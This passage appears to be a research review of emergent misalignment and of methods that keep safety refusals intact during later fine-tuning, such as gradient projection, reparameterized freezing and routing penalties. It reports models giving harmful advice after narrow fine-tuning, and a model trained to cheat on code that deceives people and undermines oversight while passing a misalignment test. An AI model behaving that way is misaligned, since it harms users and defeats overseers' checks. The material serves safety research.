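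*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to incorrect advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Asked for ways to get money fast, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice or secure code did not have this effect. The models generalized from the wrongness of the answers, so the result does not mean that learning to program corrupts a model's values.

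To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They then did the following:

1. They recorded which features became more active on the test questions after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 most promising.
2. They added each of these features to the activations of the original model, to see whether it would start giving malicious answers.
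3. They subtracted the features from the misaligned models, to see whether they would stop.

Ten features had strong effects in both directions. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, who behave badly on every subject.

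The dot-product formula describes the same mechanism. If a feature is active both when the model writes insecure code and when it answers a question about money, training on the code changes the answer. Sparse autoencoder features are sparse, but sparsity doesn't prevent this interference when the two tasks share one of the few active features. French's Congress network failed for the same reason.

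Later work supports parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and suppressing these features brought misaligned models close to normal. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared how fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The shifts overlapped to a moderate or high degree, as one would expect if narrow training affects shared representations.

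Wang and colleagues found that retraining on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model retrained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining could therefore reverse the broad change in character while leaving some of the habit of writing insecure code, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate.

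The robustness of the phenomenon is disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, and that the result depended on features of the data other than its meaning. With better-matched data, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Their internal representations drifted back and forth during both misalignment and realignment, with little evidence of a stable signature of misalignment. This is hard to reconcile with a single persona feature that rises and falls with behavior, though the steering experiments are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation during training.

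Domingues and colleagues list the main rivals to the persona account. Some researchers argue that the model infers an intention from its training data, and others point to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each account rests on different models and data. On any of these accounts, training on one narrow subject can change what a model recommends on others.

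### What a refusal rate leaves out

Both sides of the safety-subspace dispute measured safety by how a model responds to malicious instructions. This measure is convenient because harmful requests are easy to collect and refusals are easy to recognize, but it covers only a small part of what "values" means.

Emergent misalignment involves more than losing the habit of refusing. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It gave misaligned answers to 7% of their test questions, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as it did the safety-trained version.

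A model can also pass a test of misalignment while its values deteriorate in other ways. Wang and colleagues trained one model to cheat on programming problems. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but it deceived people and undermined oversight more often, and its toxic persona feature was more active. In a separate experiment, the same feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

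Domingues and colleagues designed a test, EMERGE, that reveals such differences. It has 3,202 questions on eight kinds of bad behavior and reports refusals separately. Refusing counts as good behavior for four kinds, including dangerous content and abuse, but the judge cannot score a refusal for the other four (deception, hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination). The team applied EMERGE to eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 data sets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

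A model could refuse every malicious instruction and still recommend a pyramid scheme to someone who innocently asks how to make money. The projection and gradient experiments would not register this as a change in values. They also did not test honesty, so it is unknown whether honesty depends on as few directions as refusal does, or whether ordinary training moves the model against those directions.

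## Whether protecting value-relevant directions preserves values in later training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo much of a model's safety training. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1 8B answered rose from 1.5% to 14.5% after training on math and to 45% after training on code. After 20 passes through the code data, the share rose from 24% to 62% for Mistral 7B and from 12% to 53% for Qwen-2.5 7B. Task accuracy kept rising, so a developer who tracked only that would have seen no reason to stop.

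The damage accumulates when a model learns several subjects in turn. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-2 7B on medicine, then law, then code. They scored safety out of 100 by averaging tests of how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are, and how free they are of social bias. The score fell from 91.4 before this training to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law, and 43.6 after code.

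The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the new training data. Newer methods restrict the weight updates, based on the finding that safety gradients lie mostly in a few directions. They don't require those directions to affect only safety.

### Removing the part that conflicts

Zhang and colleagues call their method safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). Each training step works as follows:

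1. SPF computes the gradient g for the new task from a batch of examples, and the gradient g_s for safety from a single refusal.
2. It takes the dot product of the two. If the result is zero or positive, the step should not harm safety, and SPF applies the task gradient unchanged.
3. If the result is negative, SPF finds the largest directions of the safety gradient (about ten are enough) and makes them the columns of a matrix U.
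4. It removes the part of the task gradient that lies along those directions, with the kind of projection that Ponkshe and colleagues applied to whole updates:

g_new = g − U·Uᵀ·g

The argument for this formula treats the safety loss (the model's error on safety examples) as linear near the current weights, so a small weight change Δ changes the loss by about g_s·Δ. SPF's change is −η·g_new, where η is the learning rate, and it has no component along the columns of U. If g_s lies entirely in the span of those columns, g_s·Δ is zero and the step leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order.

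If the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), an ordinary step with learning rate η raises the safety loss by 0.6η. SPF changes the task gradient to (0, 0.8), which leaves the safety loss unchanged. The task loss then falls by 0.64η instead of η, so the step makes 36% less progress on the task. That percentage equals the share of the task gradient's squared length that lies in the protected directions. It would be 1% if the cosine between the gradients were −0.1, and 100% if the gradients were directly opposed.

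The table shows the share of harmful requests that two models answered after five passes through harmless data:

| Model and training data | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, math | 1.5% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, math | 23.6% | 29.4% | 22.4% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 30.1% | 4.2% |

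SPF barely reduced task performance. Llama's math accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.7%, compared with 84.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, and its code score was 98.0, compared with 98.3. But when Zhang and colleagues protected 100 or 1,000 directions, math accuracy dropped noticeably, as it had for Ponkshe and colleagues.

Mistral ended up far safer than it began, whereas a method that only prevents damage should at most keep safety at its starting level. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety can only increase under SPF because it lets through any training step that happens to help safety and blocks the harmful part of the others. Another possibility is that the model became more likely to refuse any request. Their main results cover math, code and general knowledge, but not how often the model refuses harmless requests.

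### Why mixed-in examples do less

Mixing adds the two gradients in a fixed proportion. In the example above, a 10% weight on safety gives 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.44, 0.72). A descent step on this gradient still raises the safety loss. With gradients of equal length, safety needs a weight of 37.5% to prevent this. If the cosine were −0.1, a weight of about 9% would be enough.

The right proportion therefore depends on the task and changes during training as the gradients shift. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on four kinds of task and found that the ranges that gave a good balance differed between tasks, and some barely overlapped.

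Mixed-in safety examples also have little effect until refusals start to weaken. A gradient grows with the model's error, so while the model still refuses as it should, the safety gradient is small and hardly opposes the task gradient. SPF uses the direction of the safety gradient but not its size, so it can protect refusals before they weaken. After 20 passes, mixing had reduced Llama's failures only from 14.5% to 13.5% on math and from 45% to 38.5% on code.

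Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) also report mixed results in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They fine-tuned six models on math and measured how often harmful requests, plain or disguised, succeeded. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, mixing in safety examples made the four Llama models safer but the other two less safe. The success rate was 6.7% instead of 3.6% for Qwen-2.5 7B, and 8.5% instead of 5.4% for Gemma-2 9B.

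### When the weights move far

The first-order argument holds only for small changes, because the safety loss is curved. Suppose the loss is x + y²/2, where x and y are weights that both start at 0. The gradient there is (1, 0), so a method that protects this direction leaves training free to change y. Moving y to 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.005. Moving it to 1 raises the loss by 0.5 and changes the gradient to (1, 1), so a further small change to y affects the loss as much as the same change to x.

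Recalculating the gradient after every step of 0.1 works much better. It keeps the weights close to the curve on which the safety loss is constant, and ten steps raise the loss by at most 0.05. SPF therefore recalculates the gradient at every step. Some drift remains, and Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on it that grows with the learning rate, the number of steps and the amount by which the task improves.

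The proof assumes more favorable conditions than the experiments provided. It assumes that each update is exactly orthogonal to the safety gradient, but the ten largest directions hold only 85–90% of that gradient's energy. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the change to each weight separately. For example, the update (0.5, −0.5) is orthogonal to a safety gradient of (1, 1), but if the optimizer doubles the second number, the update becomes (0.5, −1), which is not.

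SPF nevertheless kept failures near zero in longer training runs. In the closest outside check, Guo and colleagues tested SafeGrad, an earlier method that also removes the conflicting part of each task gradient, and it lost 24 points of safety over their three subjects. SafeGrad differs from SPF in its details, so this result does not refute Zhang and colleagues' figures, but neither Guo and colleagues nor Kim, Won and their colleagues included SPF itself in their comparisons.

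### Several subjects in a row

SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues' own method, combines projection with other safeguards. Before training, it computes the gradients of 500 safety examples with respect to the LoRA weights and finds the directions in which they are largest. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the total. During training, it removes the part of each task gradient along these directions. It uses the same formula as SPF but applies it whether or not the gradients conflict.

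Strict removal can stop a layer from learning if the task needs the same directions, so SafeAnchor puts back a fraction α of what it removed:

α = max(0, 1 − 0.5 × F)

Here F is the total size of the safety gradients in that layer. A layer with F = 0.5 gets back 75% of the removed part, and one with F = 2 gets back nothing. Guo and colleagues present this as a way to loosen the constraint on layers where task and safety overlap, but the formula doesn't measure overlap. A layer that is very important to both keeps the strictest constraint, which limits learning the new skill there.

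SafeAnchor has two further safeguards. It penalizes changes in the model's answers to the safety examples, and after each subject it checks the refusal rate on 200 other harmful requests. If the rate has dropped by more than 5%, it trains briefly on safety examples and the current subject together. The table gives the scores for Llama-2 7B after medicine, law and code:

| Method | Safety score | Skill in the new subjects |
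|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Strict projection only | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Loosened projection only | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Complete SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Mixing recovered less than half of the lost safety, and projection recovered most of it. The pattern was the same on Mistral 7B, where the safety score started at 88.7 and fell to 39.2 under ordinary LoRA, 61.2 with mixing and 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

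Loosening the projection improved both safety and skill, which is odd if the part of each gradient that projection removes is harmful. This may be because strict projection also discards steps that would have helped safety, while SPF keeps them.

The safety directions move during training, so SafeAnchor recalculates them after each subject. Without this step, its final safety score was 80.1, five points lower. Even with it, the score fell by about two points per subject. After two more subjects, finance and science, the score was 81.6, compared with 50.9 with mixing and 24.9 with ordinary LoRA. At that rate, ten subjects would lower the score by about 20 points. Guo and colleagues add that a long enough sequence could use up the directions left for learning, though they saw no sign of this after five subjects.

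General defenses against forgetting did much less to preserve safety. EWC ended with a score of 52.1 and O-LoRA with 48.7. O-LoRA protects only the earlier tasks in the sequence, so it does not cover the refusals the model had learned before the first task.

### Protecting skills from safety training

The same projection can also be used to protect general ability during safety training. Safety training tends to make a model somewhat worse at other things, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat part of this loss as catastrophic interference, with general ability as the old learning and safety as the new.

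Their method takes a gradient from each of several small data sets that represent abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. It removes the part of every safety update that lies along these gradients, and recomputes the gradients periodically as the weights change. To first order, the remaining update leaves the loss on each data set unchanged. Averaged over benchmarks of safety and general ability, the gain from two-stage safety training rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen-2.5 7B, and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1 8B. Sun and colleagues claim only a local guarantee, and they name other causes of the tax that projection would not fix, such as badly chosen data.

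Projecting the safety update protects the model's skills during safety training, but it doesn't necessarily protect safety during later training on math or code. The damage from that later training depends on how sensitive refusals are to the weights that math or code relies on. The projection changes the direction of the safety update without changing that sensitivity.

### Freezing weights in better coordinates

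A developer could freeze the weights that matter most for refusals instead of correcting each update. Kim, Won and colleagues tried this on a safety-tuned Llama-2 7B. With nothing frozen, harmful requests succeeded 53.8% of the time after fine-tuning. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights lowered this to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, so fine-tuning still did considerable damage even with half the weights frozen.

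They attribute this to the coordinates in which a network stores its weights. Suppose that refusals depend on the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ doesn't protect the sum, because training can still change w₂. But we can describe the same weights by their sum and difference. Freezing the sum then protects refusals completely, while training can still change the difference to learn the new task.

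WSR-Tune records each layer's activity on safety examples and rotates the weights to line up with the main directions of that activity. It then freezes the coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive. With 10% of coefficients frozen in the new coordinates, harmful requests succeeded 14.7% of the time, less often than with 50% frozen in the original coordinates.

On a different starting model, the rotation made less difference. For Llama-2 7B Chat, WSR-Tune cut the success rate from 20.8% to 6.9%, but freezing important weights in the ordinary coordinates already cut it to 9.2%, with slightly better math. Most of the benefit there came from choosing what to freeze. Its advantage over mixing also varied:

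| Model | Harmful success, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful success, mixing | Harmful success, WSR-Tune | Task accuracy, mixing | Task accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.8% | 13.6% | 6.9% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 10.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 46.6% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.3% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 5.4% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 70.9% | 70.8% |

Some other methods kept Llama-2 7B at least as safe as WSR-Tune did, but largely by stopping it from learning. Two of them held the harmful success rate below 6% but left math accuracy at about 20%, half the level ordinary fine-tuning reached. Kim, Won and colleagues did not include SPF or SafeAnchor in this comparison.

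### Keeping harmful requests on their old routes

A mixture-of-experts model can lose its refusals even if the experts that produce them never change. Earlier studies found that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts and that models are much less safe without those experts. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such requests still reach the same experts after fine-tuning.

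They compared the routing weights p that the original model gave its experts with the weights q after fine-tuning, for the last token of a harmful request:

drift = the sum over experts of p·log(p/q)

When a router splits a request 0.73 to 0.27 between two experts, the drift is 0 if fine-tuning leaves the split unchanged, 0.11 if it makes the split even, and 0.46 if it swaps the two experts' weights.

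Kim, Song and colleagues fine-tuned three mixture-of-experts (MoE) models on 5,500 ordinary instructions. As training went on, drift on harmful requests grew and the models gave more harmful answers. The two were strongly correlated, but that alone proves little, since any two quantities that grow during training will correlate.

In most of the experiments, LoRA trained only the attention layers, so the router and the experts kept their weights. Routing still changed because the attention layers gave the router different inputs. Freezing the router and every expert would therefore not have prevented the drift.

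The SafeMoE method adds a penalty equal to the drift from the original model's routing, averaged over 100 harmful requests and all layers. It first sharpens the routing weights so that the penalty falls mainly on the highest-ranked experts. The penalty requires a record of how the original model routed those requests, but no refusals to train on. SafeMoE applies it about once per pass through the data, which added 2% to the training time.

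The main tests used 5,000 examples of a task, either summarizing conversations or writing database queries in SQL, together with 500 harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models then answered unsafely:

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 62% | 46% | 5% |
| OLMoE, SQL | 64% | 41% | 17% |
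| Qwen1.5 MoE, summaries | 49% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5 MoE, SQL | 37% | 8% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V2, summaries | 70% | 25% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V2, SQL | 72% | 21% | 4% |

Both remedies kept task scores within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the penalty reduced both drift and harmful answers, which is better evidence that routing matters than the correlation is. But these figures do not show how much SafeMoE helps when all the training data is harmless.

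A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can also route inputs correctly while its experts remain unsafe. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety training can improve an MoE model largely by changing its routes, and that the gains collapse when the original routing is restored.

In their developers' tests, SPF, SafeAnchor and SafeMoE also weakened deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safety training, without stopping all of them.

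### Whether a protected value reaches a new skill

A value has to apply to skills the system learns later, just as someone who learns chemistry after learning not to hurt people should apply that rule to the new knowledge. A method can preserve every old refusal but fail to extend the value to new skills.

For example, a layer might have one unit that responds to harmful intent and another that responds to programming, and the model refuses when the layer's output is positive. An old harmful request is (1, 0), a harmless programming exercise is (0, 1), and a harmful programming request is (1, 1). After safety training, the weights are (1, 0). The old request and the harmful programming request both activate the intent unit, so both get an output of 1 and the model refuses both.

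The model now learns to help with programming exercises, with a target of −1. The delta rule changes the weights to (1, −1). The old harmful request still gets 1, so a test of such requests would show no change. But the harmful programming request now gets 0, and the model no longer clearly refuses it. Projection would not have prevented this, because the update (0, −1) is orthogonal to the direction that the old refusals use.

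Complete separation would be worse. If a harmful programming request activated only the programming unit, the refusal learned earlier would not apply, and training on the programming exercises would teach the model to comply. A similar problem could arise in an MoE model whose new skill has its own experts. SafeMoE's penalty holds the routes of 100 known harmful requests in place, but a harmful request that depends on the new skill might be routed to the new skill's experts.

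The published tests of these methods do not measure this effect. Guo and colleagues taught their models medicine, law and code, then scored safety on general benchmarks, with no separate score for harmful uses of those three subjects. Zhang and colleagues and both teams led by researchers named Kim also used general collections of harmful requests. These collections may include a few requests that draw on the new skill, but an average score would hide the results on those requests.

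Some indirect evidence suggests that values do not automatically carry over from one area to another. When Zhang and colleagues derived the protected directions from a refusal about one kind of harm, SPF prevented that kind almost completely but did not always prevent others. Directions derived from refusing a general request to bypass safety checks gave broader protection. However, training on correct health advice almost eliminated the broad misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in GPT-4o, so good conduct learned in one area can spread to others. It presumably spreads through features the areas share, and complete separation would remove this sharing.

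Training on safety examples from the new subject would address the gap. In the two-unit layer, one correction that teaches the model to refuse the harmful programming request changes the weights to (1.5, −0.5). The outputs are then 1.5 and 1 for the two harmful requests and −0.5 for the harmless exercise, so all three have the right sign. Projection alone cannot teach the model to refuse the programming request, because it only limits how training can change the weights.

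Developers could use WSR-Tune and mixed-in safety examples together. When Kim, Won and colleagues added WSR-Tune to the safety examples on Llama-2 7B, harmful success fell from 13.6% to 9.5% and math accuracy rose from 38.4% to 39.3%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, harmful success fell from 5.8% to 2.9%. The experiment shows that the two remedies work together, but because the safety examples were general, it doesn't show that the model would refuse to misuse what it had just learned.
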